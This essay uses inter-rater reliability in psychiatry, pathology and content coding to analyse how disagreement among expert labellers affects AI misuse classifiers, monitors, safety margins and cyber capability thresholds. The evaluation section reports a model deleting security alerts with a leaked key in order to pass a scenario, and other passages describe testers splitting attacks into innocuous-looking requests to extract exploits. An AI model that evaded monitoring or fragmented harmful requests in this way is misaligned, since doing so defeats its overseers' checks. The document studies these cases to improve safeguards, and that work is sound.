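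Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that this standard was too low. Spitzer and Williams had run the DSM-III field trials in the 1970s, in which the overall kappa was 0.66 for patients who had separate interviews. From this, they argued that clinicians could reach at least 0.6 in ordinary practice, and that anything lower was a cause for concern. They also noted that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result "poor". A critic writing in Psychiatric Times said that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take psychiatry back more than 30 years, to before DSM-III.

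The medical studies show how often doctors agree, which is different from how often they need to agree. The DSM-III result is also a doubtful benchmark. Kraemer's group replied that clinicians in the older trials had chosen which patients to assess, and that the researchers had trusted them to work independently. The samples were also small. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three or fewer cases.

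Kraemer's group defended kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a few random errors can obscure a weak signal. If clinicians diagnose a disorder in 5 percent of patients with a kappa of 0.2, a patient diagnosed in one assessment has a 24 percent chance of being diagnosed in a second, compared with 4 percent for a patient not diagnosed in the first. A positive first diagnosis is therefore informative. This defense doesn't cover major depression, however, which clinicians diagnosed in 19 to 37 percent of patients at the four adult sites. Regier and colleagues, who published the results, called kappas of 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and suggested that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses with kappas below 0.60.

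If experts labeled 5 percent of an AI company's outputs harmful with a kappa of 0.2, a second expert would reject about three-quarters of the first expert's harmful labels. The labels would still be useful for choosing which outputs a second expert reads. For each kind of action it might take, the company could decide in advance how often a second expert must confirm the labels. Setting the standard first, as Kraemer's group did, at least prevents the company from choosing one that its results happen to meet.

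### Shared information

Two clinicians who interview a patient separately may ask different questions, get different answers, or interpret the same answer differently. If both watch a recording of one interview, they can disagree only because they interpret it differently. In the DSM-IV trials, many pairs of clinicians rated the same videotape. In the DSM-III trials, two clinicians rated the same interview for about a third of patients.

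When raters judge the same interview, their agreement can also hide mistakes. If the interviewer never asks about past episodes of mania, neither rater has much reason to diagnose bipolar disorder, so they will agree even though both may be wrong. Agreement on a recording therefore tends to overstate how often two clinics would give a patient the same diagnosis.

Another way to reduce the differences is to have every clinician follow the same script. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026) combined 535 kappas from 46 studies in which patients went through a standardized interview twice. The average kappa was 0.69. It was 0.55 for psychoses unrelated to mood disorders, 0.74 for bipolar disorders and 0.81 for opioid use disorders, the highest of any diagnosis. These figures are mostly higher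 than those from the DSM-5 trials, where clinicians interviewed in their own way, but the patients were different and the studies varied widely. Xie and colleagues conclude that a standard structure may not be enough to make diagnoses consistent.

Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed the interview by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor read up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses, which the researchers grouped into broader categories. Although every doctor who read a case had the same information, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors agreed about 55 percent of the time. Fully trained psychiatrists showed no statistically significant advantage over residents, and years of experience made no significant difference.

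Agreement varied widely between cases. In the bipolar case, 94 percent of doctors chose the diagnosis that Boberg and colleagues had intended, and 88 percent did so in the depression case. But only 37 percent recognized schizophrenia in a case with prominent obsessive symptoms, while 41 percent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Two doctors would agree on that case about a third of the time. In another schizophrenia case, slightly more doctors chose a personality disorder than schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues conclude that the doctors were weighing the same symptoms differently rather than guessing. Under the official rules, the psychotic symptoms should have taken precedence.

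Boberg and colleagues suggest that an alpha of 0.48 may be an upper bound for routine practice, since real patients don't come with a clear summary. That is plausible for these nine cases, but the four that described schizophrenia or a related disorder were the hardest, and alpha could have been much higher with a different selection. The depression case also shows how much a clear description helps. Nearly nine in ten doctors agreed on it, whereas clinicians in the DSM-5 trials, who saw real patients with overlapping problems, had poor agreement on depression.

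Experts labeling a saved cyber transcript all see the same words, like clinicians rating a recorded interview. But judging uplift also requires finding out what existing tools can do, which is more like conducting the interview. One expert might test three scanners while another relies on memory. A study that gives everyone the same list of tools, as the moving baseline requires, will miss the disagreement that arises in daily work when experts do their own research. A more informative study would give the list to only some of the experts. The difference in kappa between the two groups would show how much of the disagreement comes from research rather than judgment.

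Agreement also depends on how much context raters have. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, notes that clinicians in the trials had to reach a diagnosis from one interview with minimal outside information. Raters who see a single AI response without the rest of the session have similarly limited information.

### Borderline categories

Pathologists diagnose breast cancer by looking at tissue under a microscope, and the tissue is the same for every reader. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each classified 60 biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per biopsy. Three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The four categories were harmless tissue; atypia, which means abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which means abnormal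 cells still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | Not possible |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | Not possible | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75 percent of the time, but for atypia they did so less than half the time. Raters can err in either direction on a category in the middle of a scale, but that doesn't fully explain the low agreement on atypia, because DCIS is also in the middle and pathologists matched it 84 percent of the time. The boundaries between atypia and its neighboring categories seem particularly hard to see or to define.

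The specialists also had trouble with atypia. Before they discussed the cases, their individual diagnoses matched the final one 80 percent of the time for atypia, compared with 97 percent for DCIS. These figures overstate their agreement, because each specialist had a say in the final diagnosis.

The DSM-5 trials show a similar pattern at one site. At the University of California, Los Angeles, kappa was 0.80 for major neurocognitive disorder and 0.18 for the mild form, although the two diagnoses were about equally common. But at the Mayo Clinic the kappas were 0.75 and 0.76, so a mild category doesn't have to be unreliable.

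Anthropic's two dual-use categories, and the "minimal" and "meaningful" levels on Irregular's scale, are the cyber labels most like atypia, because they lie between clearer extremes. Agreement on them could be as low as it was for atypia even if overall agreement is high. The biopsy set deliberately included many difficult cases, and atypia made up 30 percent of it, compared with 4 to 10 percent of ordinary biopsies. In a more typical set, the same pathologists would have had a higher overall score without being any better at recognizing atypia.

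The pathologists had some idea of when they might be wrong. They matched the reference diagnosis 82 percent of the time when they didn't want a second opinion and 63 percent when they did. Asking cyber experts to mark the labels they are unsure of would take very little effort. It wouldn't catch every error, though, because the pathologists differed from the reference on 18 percent of the slides where they didn't want a second opinion.

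Practice made a modest difference. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who saw 20 or more. Years of experience made no clear difference for psychiatrists or CVSS users, so recent practice with the specific task may matter more than seniority. However, the pathologists worked without standard definitions or training for the study, so written criteria might have helped the less practiced ones catch up.

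### Harmful posts

Content coding means sorting texts into categories according to written rules. Agreement between coders is evidence about the rules only if the coders work independently, because coders who confer can choose the same label for reasons that aren't in the rules.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Three workers read each post and used the same written definitions to decide separately whether it contained conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The average alpha was 0.62, just below Krippendorff's lower limit. This average overstates agreement because it uses the best set of annotations for each category. Wang and colleagues report that the workers' political views and other characteristics shaped how they labeled posts, so a different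 group might have produced different labels.

Wang and colleagues' 1,000 posts are about 1 percent of a larger collection. They justify this sample size with simulations suggesting that 1 percent is enough to check a classifier if agreement between coders is above 0.7, but they report lower agreement than that. A company that checks a cyber classifier against a small expert sample could also choose too small a sample if it sets the size before it knows how well its experts agree.

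People labeling hate speech have reached both good and mediocre agreement. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, compared three public datasets in which three people had labeled each post. Average kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. All three people agreed on 87 percent of posts in the Spanish dataset, which was the most consistent, and on 69 and 70 percent in the two English ones. In each dataset, 26 to 29 percent of posts were hateful, so prevalence explains little of the difference.

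Some of the agreement depends on how Piot and colleagues prepared the data. In one dataset, they removed every post that anyone had labeled "unclear", which probably took out many of the posts people would have disagreed about. In another, they merged "offensive" with "normal", leaving only hate speech as a separate category. Medical researchers can raise agreement in a similar way by comparing obviously ill patients with obviously healthy ones. A cyber test set of only ransomware and everyday debugging would make almost any group of experts look reliable.

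Merging categories usually raises agreement, but its effect on kappa depends on which boundary disappears. Suppose two experts sort 100 outputs into three categories:

| | Expert B: benign | Expert B: dual use | Expert B: prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: benign | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Expert A: dual use | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Expert A: prohibited | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The experts agree on 76 outputs, and kappa is 0.60. If we merge dual use with prohibited, they agree on 92 outputs and kappa rises to 0.84. If we merge dual use with benign instead, they agree on 84, but kappa falls to 0.46. The experts can tell ordinary work from risky work but have much more trouble deciding which risky work to prohibit, so reporting only the kappa of 0.84 would leave out the harder decision.

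Merging categories can hide important differences, as the biopsies show. If we count atypia as benign, pathologists put 83 percent of the atypia slides in the correct, broader category, up from 48 percent. But patients with atypia may need closer monitoring, and the merged label no longer identifies them. Merging the two dual-use categories would similarly hide the difference between scanning a public website and writing an exploit.

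Piot and colleagues argue that disagreement about hate speech is not always an error, because people from different backgrounds can reasonably interpret the same post differently. Disagreement among cyber experts about how much risk to accept is not always an error either.

### Limits of the analogy

Patients sometimes exaggerate or hide symptoms, but few study the diagnostic criteria to fall just outside a category. Attackers have good reason to make their requests fall just outside the harmful category. When a company blocks open requests for malware, attackers can reword them or split them into harmless-looking steps, and more of the harmful traffic will then look borderline. Experts could therefore agree less often on this year's requests than they did when the company measured agreement on last year's. People who post hate speech also adapt, for example by using coded language, so content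 coding is a closer comparison than medicine in this respect.

Medical labels are also more stable. A pathologist today can look at a slide from 2011 and see the same cells, but the baseline for uplift changes as tools improve. Experts who give an old output the same label a year later may be consistent, or they may not have kept up with the tools.

Doctors can often find out later how a patient's illness developed. Experts who label AI outputs will rarely learn whether an output helped with a real attack, so they have less chance to correct bad labeling habits. But cyber experts can often test an exploit within minutes, so agreement about whether code works should be higher than the psychiatric figures, provided the experts run it.

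Careful sampling can partly overcome the problem of rarity. In Houston, 47 percent of clinic patients qualified for the PTSD group, but Regier and colleagues took only 18 percent of their sample from it, which left more room for patients with rarer conditions. They then weighted the results so that kappa described the clinic's normal mix of patients. An AI company could do the same by having experts read extra high-risk outputs and weighting the results to match those outputs' actual share of traffic. Even so, the DSM-5 trials found too few patients to give a reasonably precise kappa for eight diagnoses. Seriously harmful outputs are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic than those disorders were in the clinics. A company would have to search for them with a classifier or keywords, and its experts would not see the kinds of harm that the search missed.

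## How label errors affect misuse classifiers

Suppose two experts disagree about whether a short program that crashes a server by triggering a known flaw is a patch test or an exploit. Their disagreement affects one label if they are labeling a sample of outputs, but it could affect every customer who asks for such a program if they are drafting the rules for a misuse classifier.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

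Companies often generate a classifier's training examples from written rules, partly because real attacks are rare and customers' conversations are private. Experts then contribute mainly by helping to draft the rules and by checking the results.

The August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards shows how much a change in the rules can affect a classifier. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. After it rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail and retrained the classifier, the number of biology requests that Fable handed to a less capable model fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Experts commented on the rules, but Anthropic doesn't mention asking them to label the training examples.

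Anthropic earlier worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude models for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary discussion of energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts from the agency's examples. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

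The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so even a set of 1,000 would have contained only about 270 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200 would flag none of those 270 about a quarter of the time. In real traffic, where hardly anyone asks about building nuclear weapons, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

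After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The test prompts had been either clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They also couldn't reveal a mistake in NNSA's list, because the agency supplied both the list and the examples the test was based on.

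Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how the company assembled examples of cyber misuse by collecting exchanges that broke its rules, adding versions that imitate jailbreaks, and then adding attacks generated by automated testers. If the original collection includes the crashing program as an attack, the classifier may receive many reworded versions of it, all with the same questionable label.

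Anthropic has since decided a similar case in the developer's favor. An automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate known vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't treat this as a failure, because its current policy permits such inputs. Similar output from Fable 5 had helped bring about the export controls in June.

### Random errors and consistent ones

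If the training data contains 200 requests for harmless programs like this one, and experts independently mislabel each with a probability of 20 percent, about 160 labels will be right and 40 wrong. The classifier can still learn that such requests are usually harmless, and more examples will make the pattern clearer. But if one expert labeled all 200 and considers these programs exploits, every label will be wrong, and another 2,000 labels from the same expert would only make the classifier more confident in the mistake.

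In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used simulated data and found that machine learning can tolerate labels with low reliability if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, such as one person overusing a label, the data can be unsuitable even when reliability is above 0.8. Test results may not reveal the problem, because a classifier that has learned the pattern will score well on test labels that share it.

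A high kappa offers only limited reassurance. Two experts could agree on nearly everything except programs that trigger known flaws, and a classifier trained on one expert's labels would then be wrong about exactly those programs. Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements as well as counting them.

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan and colleagues (2013), deals with an intermediate case, in which errors are random but more common in one class than in the other. Experts might miss 20 percent of harmful outputs but wrongly mark only 1 percent of harmless ones. Natarajan and colleagues proved that if the developer adjusts training for the two error rates, a classifier trained on enough of these labels can come close to the accuracy of one trained on correct labels. One way to adjust is to give more weight to one kind of mistake.

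Cyber labels meet these conditions only partly. The method assumes that every harmful output is equally likely to get the wrong label, but some are much easier to recognize than others. The developer also needs estimates of both error rates, which kappa doesn't provide.

### A perfect classifier with imperfect labels

Label errors also distort test scores, even for a classifier that has learned nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are truly harmful, and the reference labels are correct for 80 percent of the harmful outputs and 99 percent of the harmless ones.

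| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

A perfect classifier flags the 100 truly harmful outputs and nothing else. Only 80 of those are labeled harmful, so its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are labeled harmful, appears to be 80 percent. Because 99 harmless outputs are also labeled harmful, its recall, the share of outputs labeled harmful that it flags, appears to be 80 out of 179, or 45 percent. Someone reading these scores would wrongly conclude that the classifier misses more than half of all harmful outputs.

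A classifier can learn to reproduce the labels, including their errors, only if the errors follow a pattern. Such a classifier would appear to have 100 percent precision and recall, but it would miss 20 of the 100 harmful outputs and flag 99 harmless ones. A company that chose between the two classifiers by their test scores would choose this one, even though it is worse.

The low apparent recall comes mainly from the experts' false alarms. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so a 1 percent error rate on harmless outputs produces about as many false alarms as there are harmful outputs. If the experts raised their specificity to 99.9 percent and still missed 20 harmful outputs, the perfect classifier's apparent recall would rise to 89 percent. It would rise to only 50 percent if they caught every harmful output but kept their specificity at 99 percent.

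The company could check the outputs on which the classifier and the labels disagree. The perfect classifier has only 119 of these, and a careful second reading would show that the label was wrong each time. The classifier that copies the experts' errors has none, so the company would have to ask different experts to label a fresh sample.

### How the blocking threshold moves

Most classifiers give each request or output a score, and the company chooses the blocking threshold. If the company chooses the threshold from test results, errors in the test labels will shift it.

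Suppose the classifier gives all 100 truly harmful outputs the highest scores, and the label errors are random. The ideal threshold would block only those 100. But if the company insists on 90 percent recall, it has to block about 161 of the 179 outputs labeled harmful. Blocking the 100 truly harmful outputs catches 80 of these. The other 81 are mislabeled harmless outputs scattered among the 9,900, so the company would have to lower the threshold until it blocked about 8,100 harmless outputs.

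A precision target pushes the threshold in the other direction. If the company requires 90 percent precision, no threshold can be expected to meet it, because a fifth of even the highest-scoring outputs are mislabeled. The company might then keep raising the threshold to try to reach the target, letting through more attacks each time.

Training on the flawed labels shifts the scores themselves. With random errors, a well-calibrated classifier learns the probability that an output will be *labeled* harmful, which is:

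learned probability = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true probability

With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, this gives:

| True probability of harm | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 40.5% |
| 62% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

A company that blocks everything scoring above 50 percent will let through outputs with a 60 percent chance of being harmful. At very low thresholds, scores instead overstate the chance of harm. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, the company should block anything with at least a 1 percent chance of being harmful. But label errors raise every output's score to at least 1 percent, so a threshold of 1 percent would block everything. The right threshold is 1.8 percent, less than one percentage point higher, so even a small mistake about the experts' specificity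 could matter a great deal.

### Labels in the companies' own tests

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to interpret such scores. Its recall was 88.8 percent and its precision 24.1 percent on the responses, compared with 77.8 and 37.1 percent on difficult user prompts. OpenAI says the precision is low because it chose to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

Label errors could explain some of the low precision, but probably not much. If the experts made errors at the rates in the example, independently of the monitor, the monitor's true precision on responses would be about 29 percent. But the experts probably made errors at higher rates on the borderline cases that OpenAI chose for the test, and they may have made some of the same mistakes as the monitor.

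The experts who labeled these examples also "cross calibrated" them, which presumably means they compared their labels and tried to make them consistent. OpenAI doesn't report how often the experts agreed beforehand. It acknowledges that experts may disagree about edge cases even with a shared set of categories, and that training and calibration reduce the ambiguity but don't eliminate it.

OpenAI instead used synthetic labels to test the first stage, which picks out cyber conversations. Attacks that this stage misses never reach the reasoning monitor. If the first stage sent 90 percent of harmful responses to the monitor, in line with OpenAI's minimum for cyber content, and the monitor caught 88.8 percent of those, the whole system would catch about 80 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of conversations.

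OpenAI also paid testers to look for harmful material that the monitor failed to block. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report as a real failure only if two expert labelers agreed, which they did for 132 reports (47 percent). OpenAI doesn't say how many of the other 147 the experts disagreed on and how many both rejected. It planned to use examples from the exercise in later tests of the monitor. If OpenAI used only the confirmed failures, those tests would leave out the cases on which experts disagreed, and would probably make the monitor look more reliable on borderline material than it is.

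Testers and companies can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed the requests in all 11. In one session, Fable found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four they eventually obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Labelers who judged each request separately would find no classifier errors in these sessions, but they might find four if they judged each session as a whole.

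Other tests take their reference labels from a model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, this method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag 78 of them and 99 harmless ones.

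Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier missed this misuse too, the test would count correct flags as false positives. The actual false-positive rate could therefore be below 1 percent.

Anthropic's own test of how well Fable 5.1's classifiers cover harmful cyber activity has the opposite problem. The classifiers "fully saturate" it, meaning they flag essentially every harmful example. This is only possible if the labels contain almost no errors or the classifiers reproduce the errors. The examples may be clear cases. If so, the test is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but it can't show how the classifiers handle requests that experts label differently.

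### The safety margin

Companies have to decide whether to block requests that experts can't classify confidently. Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they block many that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

A low blocking threshold gives the strictest expert more influence over what gets blocked. Suppose five experts label many similar requests and only one, always the same person, considers them harmful. A classifier trained on all the labels will learn to score such requests at about 20 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would allow them, as the majority would, but a threshold of 10 percent would block them. A company that sets a low threshold as a safety margin is therefore settling most disagreements in favor of blocking, even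 if it never discusses them.

The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are narrow and may unlock only something inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, an SC Media article, reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Fable had other new protections, so the difference can't all be attributed to the margin.

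A margin works best when the classifier is unsure. If the training labels consistently treat some kind of attack as harmless, the classifier will score it near zero, and widening the margin a little won't catch it. Similarly, a harmless activity that the labels consistently treat as an attack will score close to 100 percent, so narrowing the margin won't stop the classifier from flagging it. In both cases, the company has to correct the rules or the labels.

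### What the margin has cost

Anthropic has described the effects of its safeguards with each release since June 2026, though it has used a different measure almost every time.

| Release | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 9 | Safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average |
| Fable 5 with a new classifier, June 30 | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging; no figure |
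| Opus 5, July 24 | Classifiers expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but still likelier to trigger than Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The first figure, from Anthropic's launch announcement, covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If 2 percent of sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the average could still be below 5 percent.

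Security researchers complained of something close to that. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These are individual reports from the first days after launch. Anthropic listed secure coding as a benign use in July, so by its own rules what Suiche described was a mistake rather than a disagreement about dual use.

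In over 99 percent of cases, the June 30 classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. To make this correction, Anthropic had to accept more false alarms for programmers, even though it considered the technique harmless.

Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, so Anthropic could block less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* estimates 85 percent fewer interventions. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule.

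Raters should find this rule much easier to apply than the one for Fable 5, which required them to know whether other models could find the same flaw. Anyone with the right training can tell source code from a compiled program. But the rule is only a rough guide to harm. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, and someone who has stolen source code can now get help. Raters would probably agree more often even if their labels became no better at identifying dangerous requests.

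Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have become better at telling requests apart, or the rules may now permit more of them. The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5.2, which Pogorelec reports blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, apparently across all subjects.

To measure how many blocks are mistakes, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model label the purely defensive ones. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both blocked significantly fewer of the sessions labeled defensive than Fable 5 did. If the labeling model mistook some attackers' sessions for defensive ones, blocking them would count as a false positive. If it rejected defensive sessions that looked suspicious, the test would leave out the users whom the safeguards are most likely to block by mistake.

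Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" also varies. In the Fable 5.1 system card it means a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. In the biology update it includes very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. The same classifier, with the same labels, could therefore have a much lower false positive rate under the first definition than under the second.

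Mistaken flags can affect more than a single answer, because OpenAI also uses flags as evidence about accounts and may respond with a warning, restricted access or a ban. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of a defender's requests at random. After 200 requests, the defender has an 87 percent chance of at least one false flag, but the flags will be few and scattered. If labelers instead classed the defender's specialty as an attack, the monitor may flag almost every request, and the account will appear to show the kind of repeated high-risk activity that OpenAI looks for. OpenAI expected its monitor to flag valuable work, so it launched its trusted access program for defenders on the same day as the model.

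## How label errors affect dangerous-capability thresholds

Label errors in a dangerous-capability evaluation can affect a decision about a whole model, including who may use it and how often its safeguards interrupt ordinary work, whereas an error in a misuse classifier's labels usually affects one kind of request.

Computers score many of the cyber tests used in threshold decisions, so graders have little to disagree about. Human judgment still affects the result because people choose the tasks, rate their difficulty, decide what score is high enough, and interpret the scores.

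### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI defines High cyber capability as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model qualifies if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. Software can't directly check whether a target or vulnerability fits these descriptions. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm, concluded that each required the same three skills, and chose a benchmark for each skill.

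| Benchmark | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications | Average success rate over three attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: attacks on emulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

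GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three, though the text of the system card doesn't give the thresholds as numbers. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill that OpenAI associates with CVE-Bench, but it scored only 3 points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on that benchmark. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so 3 points is about three attempts out of 102, a difference that could easily be luck. OpenAI left out another six challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77 percent if it had failed all six and 92 percent if it had solved them all.

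The Cyber Range shows a larger improvement, but the scores depend on which scenarios OpenAI included. Without the four new scenarios among the 15, GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed 91 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 73 percent. The scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds in one out of ten attempts has an 81 percent chance of passing a scenario if it gets 16 attempts. Allowing that many is sensible if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but generous if failed attempts alert the defenders.

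Scoring can require judgment even when a model retrieves the flag. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to evade a network's defenses but set off too many alerts. It then found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended. It fixed the mistake, and the model then failed the scenario. If OpenAI had counted the first result, the Cyber Range score would have been 87 percent.

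OpenAI considers strong results on all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the emulated networks have no active defenders. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule out that the model had this capability.

Requiring a model to pass all three tests makes it easier to miss a dangerous one. If a truly High model has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and the errors are independent, it will pass all three only 73 percent of the time. Once a model does pass, the precautionary rule makes the opposite error, an unnecessary High rating, more likely.

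Different tests could have led to a different decision. On the 11 Cyber Range scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which does not have a High rating, passed seven. OpenAI also reports tests by Irregular, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100 percent of network attack attempts, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. In vulnerability research, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 80 percent of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 72 percent, and the two tied on evasion. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may explain part of the reversal. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's longer, multi-stage attack scenarios.

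### Rating the difficulty of tasks

OpenAI reports only the capture-the-flag challenges that its in-house expert rated as professional. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of truly professional challenges and 95 percent of collegiate ones. If a fifth of the challenges labeled professional are really collegiate, the model will score 67 percent. It would pass a 65 percent threshold because of the labeling errors, even though a computer scored every attempt correctly. OpenAI requires both professional and collegiate challenges to involve at least two linked steps, so this rule doesn't separate the two levels.

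Evaluators can instead measure how long people take. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) uses the time the first human team took to solve each challenge, which ranges from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. But the fastest team in a competition is not a typical expert. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) based other difficulty estimates on these times and found that models could handle only much shorter tasks than the evaluator METR had found in software engineering. Peters acknowledged that the choice of human times could explain a significant part of the gap.

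The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for them. The difficulty labels are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most in judging a powerful model.

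Such estimates can be far off. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, a professional estimated that tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but analysts needed more than 18, partly because they had to follow the benchmark's instructions instead of their usual methods. If cyber experts underestimated by the same proportion, a model credited with completing one-hour tasks would be completing tasks that take people nearly an hour and a half. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would cross any fixed threshold about two and a half months earlier than the experts' estimates implied.

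A task that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. A threshold that required a model to solve most Medium challenges would have been harder to meet than the same threshold for Hard ones.

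### When experts grade the answers

Some questions need expert judgment because they can't be scored by checking whether the model retrieved a flag. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), three biology experts scored the model's responses to 120 prompts without seeing one another's scores. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly. On scales from 0 to 10, these answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for danger. The paper reports no measure of agreement, so the 4.2 average could come from three experts who all saw a moderate risk, or from one who saw a severe risk and two who saw very little.

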